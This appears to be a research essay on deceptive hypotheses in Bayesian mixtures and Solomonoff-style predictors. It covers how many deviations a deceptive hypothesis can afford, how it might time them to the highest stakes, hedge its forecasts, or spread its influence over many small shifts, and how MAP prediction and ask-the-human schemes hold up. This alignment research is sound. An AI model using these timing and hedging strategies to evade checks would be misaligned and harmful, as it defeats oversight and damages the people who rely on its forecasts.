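
None of the odds on the right rises in expectation, so the left side doesn't either. We can check this with the rain example from the first section. Suppose the wet-season hypothesis is true and has weight 0.2, so the inverse of its weight is 5. If it rains, which has probability 0.8, the weight becomes 1/3 and the inverse becomes 3. If it stays dry, which has probability 0.2, the weight becomes 1/13 and the inverse becomes 13. The expected inverse is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 13 = 5, the same as before.

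The weight rises on average, here from 0.2 to 0.28, and *Posterior Probabilities* (2022) shows that in general each observation raises the expected weight of the true parameter. The statement about the inverse of the weight is more useful here because Ville's inequality applies to it. Cohen and colleagues use the inequality to show that the chance that the true hypothesis's weight ever falls to a level α is at most α divided by its prior weight. For the wet-season hypothesis, the chance that the weight ever falls to 0.02 is at most one in ten.

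Cohen's remark was a reply to Hubinger, who had suggested that deceptive hypotheses might copy the truth perfectly until they had pushed it out of the small group of top hypotheses that Cohen's imitation program uses. The program excludes a hypothesis whose weight is too small a fraction of the combined weight of those ranked at or above it. In the worked example, a cut-off of one in 2000 would exclude the true hypothesis for the first ten observations and admit it from the eleventh on, while a cut-off of one in 500 would exclude it throughout. Copying doesn't push it out in either case. However, the program may never use a true hypothesis that starts far enough behind, so a version of Hubinger's concern remains.

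For the worked example, the inverse of the true hypothesis's weight after n observations is

1 + 1024 + 1,047,551 / 2^n

The 1024 comes from the deceptive hypothesis and the last term from the coin. At the start, the coin's term is so large that the 1024 is a tiny part of the sum. After twenty observations the coin's term has fallen to about 1, and the 1024, which has not changed, is nearly the whole sum. The 1024 could grow in a lasting way only if realizability failed and the deceptive hypothesis predicted better than every benign one. When the true hypothesis is in the mixture, the prior fixes the deceptive hypothesis's advantage, and its posterior weight rises because competitors that predict less accurately lose theirs.

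## What each deviation costs, and the cap on the total

After thirty observations in the worked example, the deceptive hypothesis outweighs the true one by 1024 to 1. This ratio stays the same while the deceptive hypothesis copies the true one's predictions and falls when it deviates. If the deceptive hypothesis gives the actual outcome 2^−c times the probability that the true one gives it, the ratio falls by a factor of 2^c, so its base-2 logarithm falls by c bits.

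The cost c of a deviation is the deceptive hypothesis's extra log loss on that observation, compared with the true hypothesis. If the true hypothesis gave rain 80%, the deceptive one gave it 10%, and it rains, c is 3 bits. On a question with many possible answers, c is the same whether the deceptive hypothesis puts the remaining probability on one false answer or spreads it over fifty.

### Counting the deviations

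Let R be the odds before any data, which are 1024 here. Suppose that every deviation costs c bits and that the deceptive hypothesis copies the true one exactly the rest of the time. After k − 1 deviations the odds are R · 2^(−c(k−1)). Let θ be the lowest odds at which a deviation still moves the mixture's output far enough to serve its purpose. The kth deviation is then effective only if

R · 2^(−c(k−1)) ≥ θ

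log₂ R − c(k − 1) ≥ log₂ θ

k ≤ 1 + log₂(R/θ) / c

If θ is 1, the numerator is the log prior ratio, which is the number of bits of log loss the deceptive hypothesis can incur by deviating before the true one outweighs it. The formula includes the 1 because the mixture forecasts before it updates. Each deviation therefore has the influence of the weight held beforehand, and the last one can take the total log loss far past the limit. If the deviations differ in size, the log losses from all but the last must add up to at most log₂(R/θ). A hypothesis that starts with odds below θ can't make any effective deviations. With θ at 1, this applies to the deceptive hypothesis if Cohen is right that the log prior ratio is negative.

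The cap grows only with the logarithm of R, so even an enormous advantage in prior weight allows few deviations of a given size. Suppose a single hypothesis had the 2^100 advantage that Christiano thinks deceptive hypotheses might have combined. If at each deviation it gave the actual outcome 1% of the probability that the true hypothesis did, it could deviate 16 times before the true hypothesis outweighed it.

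### The worked example, continued

In the example, the true hypothesis gives each correct digit probability 1. Some time after the thirtieth observation, when the fair-coin hypothesis has too little weight to matter, the deceptive hypothesis gives the correct digit 1% and the wrong one 99%. Its weight relative to the true hypothesis then falls by a factor of 100, which is log₂(100), or 6.64 bits. It deviates in the same way twice more, at any two later times.

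| Deviation | Odds before, deceptive to true | Deceptive weight before | Mixture's probability for the correct digit | Mixture's log loss (bits) | Odds after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1024 | 99.9% | 1.1% | 6.51 | 10.24 |
| 2 | 10.24 | 91.1% | 9.8% | 3.35 | 0.1024 |
| 3 | 0.1024 | 9.3% | 90.8% | 0.14 | 0.001024 |

The first two deviations succeed, meaning the mixture confidently predicts the wrong digit. At the third, the mixture gives the correct digit a probability of 91%. This matches the formula, which gives a limit of 1 + 10/6.64 ≈ 2.5 when θ is 1, so at most two deviations can succeed.

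As long as the mixture contains a rival that never gave a false forecast, a deceptive hypothesis cannot regain the odds it loses by deviating. After the first deviation, it could forecast correctly a million times in a row and still have only 10.24 times the posterior weight of the true hypothesis, which would have made the same million correct forecasts.

The choice of θ depends on what people do with the forecast. If they act whenever the mixture gives the wrong digit a probability above 50%, the odds have to be just over 1. If they wait for 90%, the odds have to be 10, and the second deviation, made at odds of 10.24, barely qualifies. If they wait for 95%, the odds have to be about 24, and only the first deviation qualifies. For MAP prediction the threshold is 1, since it uses whichever hypothesis has more posterior weight.

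The mixture's three losses add up to 10.00 bits, although the deceptive hypothesis loses 19.93 bits. The true hypothesis has weight 1/1025 just before the first deviation, so by the standard guarantee the mixture loses at most log₂(1025) ≈ 10.00 bits over all deviations, however many there are and however large.

This also lets us count the mixture's errors instead of the hypothesis's deviations. Each time the mixture gives the correct digit a probability of 10% or less, it loses at least 3.32 bits, so this can happen at most three times. Three deviations of 6.64 bits cause only two such errors, but a hypothesis that adjusted the size of its deviations could cause all three.

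### Certainty and hedging

If the first deviation instead gives the correct digit probability zero, the mixture gives that digit probability 1/1025, or about 0.1%, and loses all 10 bits at once. The deceptive hypothesis then has weight zero, and the mixture forecasts correctly for the rest of the sequence.

Compared with the 1% version, certainty raises the mixture's confidence in the wrong digit from 98.9% to 99.9% but rules out a second deviation. Certainty is therefore the worse choice unless a single occasion matters more than everything after it. In the formula, certainty makes c infinite, so the limit is one deviation for any R.

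Cohen considered this case in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, where the predictor can stop and ask the person it is imitating what they would do. He assumed that each treacherous model errs once, and said that one such question, not n, is enough to stop a model with n times the weight of the truth. Hedging weakens this a little, because a model that always leaves 1% probability on the true answer can survive several questions. But the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of n, so Cohen is right that a model's large weight does not by itself mean that stopping it takes many questions.

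### How the 20 bits divide

Over the whole sequence the guarantee allows the mixture to lose 20 bits. With d and w again standing for the prior weights of the deceptive and the true hypothesis, this allowance splits into two parts:

log₂(1/w) = log₂(1/(d + w)) + log₂((d + w)/w)

In the example, the mixture loses 9.999 bits while it rules out the fair coin, which leaves 10.001 bits for deviations. After the third deviation, 0.0015 bits remain.

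Without the deceptive hypothesis, the mixture would have lost all 20 bits while ruling out the coin, mostly through forecasts near 50%, which anyone can see are uncertain. The deceptive hypothesis halves this phase, but the mixture loses the other 10 bits almost entirely through two confident errors, at moments the simulated agents choose. These errors make the same total loss much more dangerous.

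The split also shows that the guarantee is a loose limit on deception alone. With the other priors from the previous section, 2^−500 for the deceptive hypothesis and 2^−510 for the true one, the guarantee allows 510 bits of loss, enough for 76 errors that each lose as many bits as one of these deviations. But ruling out the coin takes 500 of those bits, so deviations can still account for only 10.

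Two commenters on Wyeth's post *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* disagree about whether such error bounds offer protection. One argues that they do, because the predictor's total error, compared with any efficient program, is at most that program's length in bits. The other thinks the bounds are useless here, because a hypothesis with goals "can wait as long as it wants" before its false prediction. The first is right that the limit stays the same however long the hypothesis waits, but the second is right that the predictor may not have reached it before the moment that matters.

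### What the count assumes

Without realizability, R is infinite and the formula gives no limit. If a benign hypothesis is used in place of the true one, every bit by which the deceptive hypothesis outpredicts the benign one between deviations adds to the total it can lose by deviating.

The derivation also assumes that the mixture is updated on the outcome. A hypothesis loses no posterior weight for a false answer that nobody checks. The second commenter on Wyeth's post gives the example of a false prediction about what would follow from an action that people are unlikely to choose.

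Assuming that a deceptive hypothesis copies exactly between deviations favours it, because honest mistakes also lose it weight on average, leaving less to lose by deviating. Uncertainty about when it will deviate has the same effect, which is why Wyeth's simulation hypothesis loses weight as suitable moments pass without an intervention. If it assigns a 1% chance of intervention to each important moment, it loses 0.0145 bits each time nothing happens, or 10 bits after about 690 quiet moments, without deviating once. A deceptive hypothesis avoids this loss only if it specifies exactly when its agents will act.

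The example's data are fully determined, so the loss from each deviation is known in advance. With random data, the loss depends on which outcome occurs. Suppose the true hypothesis gives two outcomes 50% each and the deceptive one gives one of them 99%. Half the time that outcome occurs and the deceptive hypothesis gains 0.99 bits on the true one. Otherwise it loses 5.64, so it loses 2.33 bits on average. If it starts 10 bits ahead and keeps making this deviation, the chance that it is still ahead is one half after five deviations and about 5% after ten. The cap then becomes a statement about averages and probabilities, and Ville's inequality limits the chance that the deceptive hypothesis ever gains more than a given number of bits on the true one.

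The guarantee for the mixture is weaker in the same way. Lattimore and colleagues restate Solomonoff's result that the mixture's total error, the sum of its Kullback–Leibler divergences from the true probabilities at each step, is on average at most log₂(1/w) bits, or 20 bits for the weight in the example. Their own bound holds with a chosen probability instead of on average and is much larger, about 480 bits for a probability of 99%.

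### Weight as a bettor's capital

A deceptive hypothesis gives up weight to move a forecast, much as a trader might spend money to move a price. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, studied a market in shares that pay one dollar if an event happens. Each trader follows the Kelly rule, betting to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth. As in the market of Easley and colleagues, the price is an average weighted by wealth, in this case of the traders' own probabilities. If the event happens, each trader's wealth is multiplied by their own probability divided by the price, which is Bayes' rule with wealth in place of weight.

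In this market, the guarantee for mixtures holds because no trader can own more than the total wealth, which is set to 1. If a trader starts with a share w and has total log loss L_t while the market price has total log loss L, the trader ends with w · 2^(L − L_t). That is at most 1, so L is at most L_t + log₂(1/w). Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that this holds even if an adversary chooses both the outcomes and the traders' beliefs. It therefore also holds when a trader is a deceptive hypothesis.

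Before the first of the three deviations, the deceptive trader has $1024 and the honest one has $1. On the day of the first deviation, the deceptive trader puts 99% of its money on the wrong digit, which drives the price of a share in the correct digit down to 1.1 cents. The honest trader spends the whole dollar on these shares and ends the day with $91.19, leaving the deceptive trader with $933.81. The honest trader has $929.79 after the second deviation and $1023.95 after the third. Because the deceptive trader loses money to the honest one, who corrects the price, it can keep distorting the price only until its money runs out.

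Easley and colleagues make the correspondence exact by writing the wealth ratio of two investors and the posterior odds of two models in the same form. The logarithm of each is a starting value plus one term for every observation. That term is the log ratio of the fractions of wealth the two investors had bet on the state that occurred, or of the probabilities the two models had given it. An investor who wants wealth to grow as fast as possible should therefore "bet its beliefs", putting on each state a fraction equal to its probability. A deceptive hypothesis does the equivalent as long as its forecasts match the true probabilities. When it deviates, its expected loss, in logarithms, is the divergence between what its agents know and what they forecast.

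Easley and colleagues also observe that an investor who puts nothing on a state risks permanently losing everything, so every learning strategy they study keeps at least a small fraction on each state. Certain deviations carry the same risk.

A trader can stake only part of their money, and a hypothesis can get the same effect by making its false forecast less extreme. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that a trader who stakes a fraction of the Kelly amount bets exactly as a full Kelly bettor would with a belief closer to the market price. The remaining difference is outside money. A manipulator with a rich backer can go on distorting a price after losing a fortune, whereas a hypothesis has only its prior weight and the weight it wins from other hypotheses.

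### The same count for reputations

Game theorists reached this bound while studying the value of a reputation. In their models, one long-lived player meets a series of opponents, who each play once and know what happened in earlier rounds. The opponents think the player probably does whatever maximizes their own payoff, but they give a small probability μ to a committed type, who takes the same action every time. In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Fudenberg and Levine (1989) proved that if μ is positive and the committed type takes the action the player would most like to be committed to, a sufficiently patient player gets nearly as much in any equilibrium as they would by publicly committing to that action.

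The proof rests on a limit to how often the opponents can be surprised. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, states it as follows: if the player always takes the action, there are at most log μ / log q rounds in which the opponents gave that action a probability below q. Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, gives the same limit and derives it from Bayes' rule. The committed type takes the action with probability 1, so each round divides the opponents' belief in that type by the probability they had given to the action. After any number of rounds the belief is

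μ / (product of the probabilities the opponents gave to the action)

Every surprise therefore multiplies the belief by more than 1/q, and the belief can never exceed 1.

In the standard example, a shop faces a long line of potential competitors and can either fight each one that enters or make room for it. Suppose each competitor would gain as much from entering unopposed as it would lose in a fight, so it enters only if it thinks a fight is less likely than not. If the competitors start with a one in a thousand belief that the shop is the type that always fights, and the shop does always fight, at most nine of them will ever enter. Each fight more than doubles that belief, so a tenth would take it past 1, which is impossible.

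The committed type corresponds to the true hypothesis, the opponents' expectation to the mixture's forecast, and the player who might drop the action when doing so is to their advantage to the deceptive hypothesis. In the worked example, μ is 1/1025 after thirty observations. With q at 10%, the limit is 3.01, so there can be at most three errors, as before, because the calculation is the same.

The theorem also depends on what the opponents can observe. Levine and Fudenberg say they must modify the result for games where the two sides do not move at the same time, because different strategies of the long-lived player can then look alike. A competitor who stays out never learns whether the shop would have fought. Similarly, a mixture's posterior weights do not change when no outcome tests a forecast.

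Wolitzky also describes the case where opponents see the player's actions only through noise. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson showed in 2004 that a player who is not committed then does better by deviating occasionally, because one bad signal after a long good record hardly changes what opponents expect. The deviations may be rare but never stop, and under fairly general conditions they eventually destroy the reputation.

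The outcome is different if opponents see only a limited stretch of the past, as in a 2014 model by Liu and Skrzypacz that Wolitzky also covers. The player exploits them whenever that stretch shows no offence, then rebuilds trust as the new offence passes out of view. If a mixture keeps its weights, they reflect every past deviation, so its deceptive hypotheses have no such cycle.

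## Choosing the size and the moment of a deviation

The deviation budget is measured in bits of log loss, but the harm from acting on a false forecast depends on the size of the error and what is at stake. The simulated agents choose both. With a budget of ten bits, they can make two large false forecasts or tens of thousands of slight ones, and they can save a large one for the day when it does the most damage.

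### Small shifts in an uncertain forecast

Suppose the data are tosses of a fair coin. The true hypothesis gives heads a probability of 1/2 every time, and the deceptive hypothesis gives it 1/2 + δ. A head gains the deceptive hypothesis a little and a tail loses it slightly more. The average loss per toss is easiest to write in nats, the unit of log loss with natural logarithms (one nat is 1.44 bits):

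−½ ln(1 + 2δ) − ½ ln(1 − 2δ) = −½ ln(1 − 4δ²) ≈ 2δ²

The expected loss of log posterior weight grows with the square of the shift. A shift a tenth as large loses about a hundredth as much, so a hypothesis can make a hundred times as many shifts for the same loss, for ten times the total shift. A loss of ten bits (6.93 nats) allows, on average, 340 shifts of 0.1 or 34,650 shifts of 0.01.

| Size of each shift | Fair coin: number of shifts | Fair coin: sum of shifts | Certain outcome: number of shifts | Certain outcome: sum of shifts |
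|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 340 | 34 | 66 | 6.6 |
| 0.01 | 34,650 | 347 | 690 | 6.9 |
| 0.001 | 3.47 million | 3,466 | 6,928 | 6.9 |

The last two columns are for fully determined data, where the true hypothesis gives the correct outcome probability 1 and the deceptive one gives it 1 − δ. The loss is −ln(1 − δ), which is slightly more than δ, so the sum of the shifts never exceeds the budget of 6.93 nats. Halving a shift only roughly halves the loss, so splitting a deviation into small pieces helps only where the outcome is uncertain.

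Rare events fall in between. If the true chance of an accident is 0.001, raising the forecast by 0.01 loses 0.0077 nats on average, so the budget covers about 900 such shifts, which add up to 9. Raising the forecast by only 0.0001 loses far less, and the budget covers about 1.5 million such shifts, which add up to 148.

When the deceptive hypothesis shifts its prediction by δ, the mixture moves by δ times the hypothesis's weight, which stays close to 1 until only a few bits of its log odds remain. If the odds fall from 1024 to 1 by a constant factor at each step, the mixture moves by about nine tenths of the total shift.

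The counts are also averages. After enough shifts to give an expected loss of 10 bits, a hypothesis's actual loss has a standard deviation of about 5.4 bits, whatever the size of the shifts. About half the time, the hypothesis is still ahead of the true one at that point and can make more shifts.

For the fair coin, the sum of the squared shifts is about 3.5 in every row of the table. The budget limits this sum, as in the bound on squared errors that follows from Li and Teng's inequalities. By Pinsker's inequality, a shift of δ loses the hypothesis at least 2δ² nats on average, whatever the true probability is, so a budget of ten bits limits the expected sum of squares to 3.47. Over n forecasts, the shifts can then add up to at most the square root of 3.47n, or 1.86√n, which is 186 over ten thousand forecasts and about 1,860 over a million. The average shift per forecast has to shrink towards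 zero as n increases, but the total can grow without limit.

A hypothesis can go on shifting its forecasts forever without using up its budget. If the shift at forecast number t is 0.4/t, the total expected loss is 1.05 bits. The shifts add up to only 5.8 after a million forecasts, but their sum eventually passes any number. If the shift is 0.4/t^0.6, the sum reaches 250 after a million forecasts, and the total expected loss is about 3 bits.

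Cohen raised this problem in the 2021 thread on inner alignment. Kosoy had sketched a rule for when a predictor should stop and ask the person it imitates. The rule assumed that the person's choices are deterministic, and Kosoy thought that dropping this assumption was mostly a technical matter. Cohen was less sure, because probabilities that tend to zero can still have an infinite sum, while a sequence of zeros and ones that tends to zero must eventually stay at zero, so its sum is finite. Cohen added that this might not cause trouble in Kosoy's case.

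Christiano accepted Kosoy's sketch for deterministic people, where the number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the ratio of deceptive to true prior weight. For people whose choices are partly random, Christiano expected the number to grow with the square of that ratio, because deceptive hypotheses could then make "small stochastic shifts". A ratio of a thousand would mean on the order of a million questions. Christiano gave no derivation, but the square could arise as it does with the coin, where distinguishing a shift of δ from chance takes on the order of 1/δ² tosses.

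### When small shifts do harm

The harm from a small shift depends on how people use the forecast. A program might imitate a person by drawing each action at random from the predicted probabilities. If the forecast gives a harmful action an extra probability of 0.01, the program takes that action, on average, one extra time per hundred draws. The sum of the shifts is the expected number of extra harmful actions, so for the same ten bits, shifts of 0.01 do about ten times as much harm as shifts of 0.1.

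Small shifts do less harm when the forecast is used for a yes-or-no decision. Suppose someone acts whenever the forecast is above 50%. A shift of 0.01 changes the decision only if the true probability was within 0.01 of the threshold, and in those cases the two options were almost equally good. If the true probabilities are spread evenly, the share of decisions changed and the harm from each change are both proportional to δ. The average harm is then proportional to δ², as is the loss of posterior weight, so the agents gain nothing by making smaller shifts. They could shift only the forecasts close to the threshold, but the smaller the shift, the fewer forecasts are close enough.

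Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, study people with inside information whose announcements move asset prices. Because the information is noisy, the public has trouble learning who is honest, and opportunists can manipulate prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out". A mixture has an advantage over that public, because the true hypothesis also forecasts every toss and gains an average of 2δ² nats on the liar each time.

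### Harm and the largest stakes

The stake on a given occasion is the most harm a false forecast can do on that occasion. If the budget allows N effective deviations, their total harm can reach the sum of the N largest stakes, and the budget does not limit the size of those stakes.

Suppose a predictor makes 10,000 yes-or-no forecasts about fully determined data. People act on every forecast and lose the stake if it is wrong. One stake is a million dollars and the other 9,999 are a dollar each. As in the worked example, the deceptive hypothesis is favored over the true one by 1024 to 1. It forecasts all the one-dollar questions correctly but assigns the correct answer to the million-dollar question a probability of only 1%.

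On that question the mixture gives the correct answer a probability of 1.1%, and people lose 99% of all the money at stake. The predictor is still right 99.99% of the time, with an average error of about a hundredth of a percentage point and an average log loss of 0.00065 bits. If it instead made one equally bad forecast on an occasion picked at random, people would lose $101 on average. A hundred such errors on random occasions would produce a hundred times the log loss but cost people only about $10,100.

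How much the size of the budget matters depends on how unequal the stakes are. The table gives the share of all the money that people lose over 10,000 forecasts. If each deviation gives the correct answer a probability of 1%, the ten-bit budget allows two deviations and a 100-bit budget allows 16.

| Stakes | 1 deviation | 2 deviations | 16 deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.16% |
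| Second largest is half the largest, third is a third of it, and so on | 10.2% | 15.3% | 34.5% |
| One of a million dollars, the rest one dollar | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

The cap protects very well when the stakes are equal across predictions, but hardly at all when one prediction dominates the stakes, because any hypothesis that starts with more weight than the true one has enough weight to deviate once.

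Suppose the outcomes are random, and shifting a forecast by δ does harm equal to δ times the stake and loses the agents 2δ² nats of log posterior weight. The agents then do the most harm by making each shift proportional to its stake. If no single shift is large, the total harm is √(3.47 S), where S is the sum of the squared stakes. With 10,000 stakes of one dollar, the agents would shift every forecast by 0.0186 and do $186 of harm.

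This bears on the dispute in the comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* over whether error bounds rule out programs with goals. The commenter who defends the bounds uses a computable version of Solomonoff induction, with a uniform prior over all programs up to some length and running time. The sceptic, who already knew the bound, replied that programs with goals also predict very well on average, so "they exist well below the bound".

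The 10,000 forecasts support the sceptic on this. The mixture lost 6.51 bits on the million-dollar question, out of the ten that the guarantee still allowed. If the true program were 500 bits long, that would be about 1.3% of the total loss the guarantee allows. The formula doesn't include the stakes, so the guarantee can't rule out a single disastrous forecast.

The sum of the N largest stakes is an upper limit, which agents reach only if they know when those stakes will come. If they see the stakes one at a time in random order, can compare each only with earlier ones, and can deviate only once, they face the secretary problem. The rule that gives them the best chance of deviating at the largest stake is to let about the first 37% of the stakes pass and then deviate at the first one larger than all before it. This succeeds about 37% of the time. With two deviations, the chance that one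 of them falls on the largest stake rises to about 59%. Agents who understand the events behind the data would do better, since people can usually see an election or a war coming.

### What it costs to pick a moment

A program that deviates at a moment t fixed in advance has to encode t, which takes about log₂(t) bits. Picking one of 10,000 forecasts takes 13.3 bits. If the deceptive hypothesis needed these extra bits, it would lose its ten-bit advantage and start 3.3 bits behind the true one. The mixture would then assign 91% probability to the correct answer on the million-dollar question.

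Leaving the moment open does not reduce the loss. If a hypothesis treats all 10,000 moments as equally likely, it loses weight with each moment that passes without a deviation, while the probability it gives to a deviation at the next moment rises. The product of the two stays at one ten-thousandth of its starting weight, which is again a loss of 13.3 bits.

The simplest dated program copies the true one and reverses its forecast at step t. It is about log₂(t) bits longer than the true program, so its weight starts lower and stays lower. Such programs produce the jumps in Hutter's example.

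Simulated agents don't need a date written into their program because, as Xu explains, they can recognise the moment themselves by reading the data. The program is therefore the same length whether the moment comes at the hundredth forecast or the billionth. It still needs some other reason to start with more prior weight than the true program, but it doesn't lose any of that lead by encoding a date. The agents can act only on stakes that are visible in the data before the forecast, so they can't single out a question that turns out to matter only later.

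Wei Dai argues that simulations need not lose weight as moments pass without an intervention, because simulators can stop each copy some time after intervening in it and use the computing power for a new copy that starts from the real, undisturbed history. Wyeth disagrees because, in his view, a complete theory of a simulated world also needs a pointer to the moment of the intervention.

Wyeth then argues by counting that moments with short descriptions eventually become rare. There are fewer than 2^k programs shorter than k bits, so fewer than 2^k moments have descriptions that short. At most about a million moments can have descriptions under 20 bits, which is at most about 0.1% of the first billion moments and one in a million of the first trillion. If simulators intervene only at simply describable moments, which Wyeth calls pivotal, a predictor that sees these moments pass without an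 intervention should learn that it is not in that kind of simulation.

Wyeth thinks this step is clear but doesn't settle the matter, because the description length needed to specify one forecast grows very slowly with the number of forecasts. A predictor that makes one forecast an hour makes 876,600 of them in a century, and about 20 bits are enough to specify any one of them. The possibility of an intervention could therefore influence its forecasts for many years, particularly around important moments. Twenty bits is more than the budget in the worked example but only a fifth of the 100-bit advantage that Christiano takes seriously.

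The counting also covers only descriptions that do not use the data. "The forecast on which the government will decide whether to go to war" is just as short however late the war comes, because the agents find the moment by reading the data. The argument is therefore weaker against such agents than the numbers make it look.

### Sobel's enemy

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) is the closest early model of an adviser who waits for the right moment to lie. In it, one person has to decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain, and can judge reliability only from conduct. The adviser becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, and the theory describes when the adviser benefits from exploiting that reputation. Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, write that an enemy has an incentive to behave like a friend to gain future opportunities,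 and that the partnership lasts until someone exploits it. According to Morris (1997), Sobel assumes that a friend always tells the truth. The friend therefore corresponds to the true hypothesis.

A two-round version of such a game can be solved by hand. In each round the adviser sees how a coin has landed and reports heads or tails. The listener states a probability for the result and then sees the coin. An enemy gains the round's stake times the square of the listener's error. The stake is 1 in the first round and S in the second. The listener starts 80% sure that the adviser is a friend.

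In the second round an enemy has no reputation left to protect and lies. If the listener is still 80% sure of a friend, the lie produces an error of 0.8 and gains the enemy 0.64 S. If the enemy has already lied once, the listener ignores the report, says 50%, and the enemy gains only 0.25 S. Suppose the listener expects even enemies to tell the truth in the first round, and so believes the report completely. Then:

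gain from lying in the first round = 1 + 0.25 S

gain from waiting = 0.64 S

Enemies do better by waiting if the second stake, S, is at least 2.56, so they tell the truth once and then lie. If S is below 0.8, they lie immediately. If S is between 0.8 and 2.56, they lie in the first round with some probability.

When S is above 2.56, friends and enemies both make a truthful first report, so the listener's trust stays at exactly 80%. Similarly, a deceptive hypothesis's odds don't change while it makes the same predictions as the true hypothesis.

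The comparison fails when an enemy is very likely. A listener who is 99.9% sure that the adviser is an enemy ignores the advice, but a mixture that gives a deceptive hypothesis 99.9% of the weight follows that hypothesis's forecast almost completely. This is because weight measures only belief that the hypothesis's probabilities are correct, whatever its motives. However, a mixture computes every hypothesis's forecast, while the listener hears only one report. Disagreement between the deceptive and true hypotheses is therefore visible before the outcome is known, so Cohen's program can stop and ask.

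Salonen and Wiberg give a longer example with equal stakes. A board hires someone for one term at a time. A safe candidate is worth 0.5, while a more capable one is worth 1 under the policy the board wants and 0 under the opposite policy. The board puts the chance that the capable candidate shares its preferences at one in three. It would hire the safe candidate for a single term, but over five terms it hires the capable one. A capable candidate who secretly prefers the opposite policy follows the board's policy for three terms, drops it with probability one half in the fourth, and always drops it in the fifth.

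The board's belief stays at one third for the first three terms, since both kinds of candidate act alike, and rises to one half if the fourth term also goes well. The board benefits from the pretence, with an expected total of 4.17, compared with 2.5 from hiring the safe candidate every time. But pretending reduces the candidate's satisfaction by one unit per term, so the candidate always has some reason to stop. A deceptive hypothesis, by contrast, loses no posterior weight relative to the true one while it predicts accurately, so its agents can wait to deviate until the stakes are highest, unless rival deceptive hypotheses give them a reason to act sooner.

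Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) model a spy who sits on secret information to appear ignorant. They write that in such models, exploitation usually follows trust-building and destroys the trust. In other models trust can recover. *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) includes a policy with two thresholds, borrowed from inventory management. The sender reports truthfully until trust reaches the upper threshold, deceives until it falls below the lower one, and then reports truthfully again.

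A deceptive hypothesis can regain the odds it loses by deviating only over hypotheses less accurate than the true one; its loss relative to the true hypothesis is permanent. In the worked example, its odds over the fair coin are 1024 to 1 after twenty observations. If it then deviates by giving the correct digit a probability of 1%, the odds fall to about 20 to 1, and six correct forecasts more than restore them.

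People who rely on advice can also choose the stakes. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) studies a game in which the person who acts on the advice may be biased, and one of the two sides sets how much each decision matters. If the possible conflict of interest is large, the stakes start small and grow, so a biased party always has more to gain later and has reason to behave well early on. Both sides also prefer to spread the total stakes over as many periods as possible.

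Starting with small stakes and increasing them would do little against a deceptive hypothesis. It loses nothing by forecasting accurately on small questions, and its agents would wait for the largest stakes at the end. Spreading the total evenly does help. If people can split the million-dollar decision into a hundred decisions of $10,000, each with its own forecast and each checked before the next, two deviations cost them at most $20,000.

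## Many deceptive hypotheses deviating at different times

A prior that contains one deceptive hypothesis probably contains many. When one deviates and loses its weight, the others keep theirs and can deviate later. The number of false forecasts then depends on both how much weight the deceptive hypotheses have and how the predictor combines all its hypotheses.

### An example with 1,023 deceptive hypotheses

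Suppose a predictor has 1,024 hypotheses with equal prior weights, of which one is true and the other 1,023 are deceptive. Together, the deceptive hypotheses initially outweigh the true one by 1,023 to 1, nearly the same odds as those of the single deceptive hypothesis in the worked example. Every question has a yes-or-no answer, and every hypothesis is certain of each prediction. Each deceptive hypothesis deviates once, which reduces its weight to zero.

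In a weighted majority vote, the predictor gives the answer backed by the hypotheses with more total weight. If that answer is wrong, those hypotheses drop out, removing at least half of the remaining weight. Of the 1024 hypotheses, at most 512 are left after the first error, 256 after the second, and one after the tenth. That one is the true hypothesis, so the vote errs at most log₂(1024) = 10 times, no matter when the deceptive hypotheses deviate.

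The number of errors does depend on the timing. The table counts a tied vote as an error.

| How the 1,023 deviate | Moments when some hypothesis disagrees | Errors of the majority vote | Errors of MAP prediction, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| In groups of 922, 92 and 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| In groups of 512, 256, 128 and so on down to 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| One at a time | 1,023 | 1 (the last, a tie) | 1,023 |

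Dividing the weight among many hypotheses does not raise the mixture's total log loss, which is 10 bits in every row because the true hypothesis starts with a weight of 1/1024 and ends with a weight of 1. In the second row, the mixture gives the correct answer a probability of 10% or less all three times, the most such errors that a total loss of 10 bits allows. In the last row, the first 992 deviations contribute 5 of the 10 bits and the last 31 contribute the other 5.

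MAP prediction is much more vulnerable because it follows one hypothesis at a time, so a single deviation is enough to make it wrong. If the deceptive hypotheses have slightly different weights, all a little above the true one's, MAP follows the heaviest until that hypothesis deviates, then the next heaviest, and it can err 1,023 times before it reaches the true hypothesis.

This happens only if the hypotheses deviate in order of weight, heaviest first. If they deviated in a random order, MAP would be following the deviating hypothesis only seven or eight times on average. But a deviation has no effect unless MAP is following that hypothesis, so simulated agents who can tell when MAP is following theirs have a reason to wait until then, which produces the worst order.

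Cohen makes the same comparison in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. If the true hypothesis has prior weight w, the error bound grows with the logarithm of 1/w for the full Bayesian average, but with 1/w itself for MAP prediction. When w is one in a million, 1/w is a million and its base-2 logarithm is about 20. Poland and Hutter showed that the MAP bound is sharp in general, so removing the difference would require further assumptions about the hypotheses.

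### When to stop and ask

Ten errors that each do little harm may be tolerable, but not even one catastrophic error is. A predictor that imitates a person can avoid errors by asking the person what to do whenever it is in doubt, but Christiano used a simple case to argue that it might have to ask very often.

A predictor has N hypotheses about a person whose choices are deterministic, and only one hypothesis is true. The predictor faces N decisions. On one of them, which nobody can identify in advance, all N − 1 deceptive hypotheses recommend the same catastrophic action and only the true one disagrees. On each of the others, one deceptive hypothesis wrongly predicts that the right action is catastrophic, and the rest are correct. The predictor sees one hypothesis disagree with all the others every time, so it can't tell the decisions apart and has to ask the person about each one.

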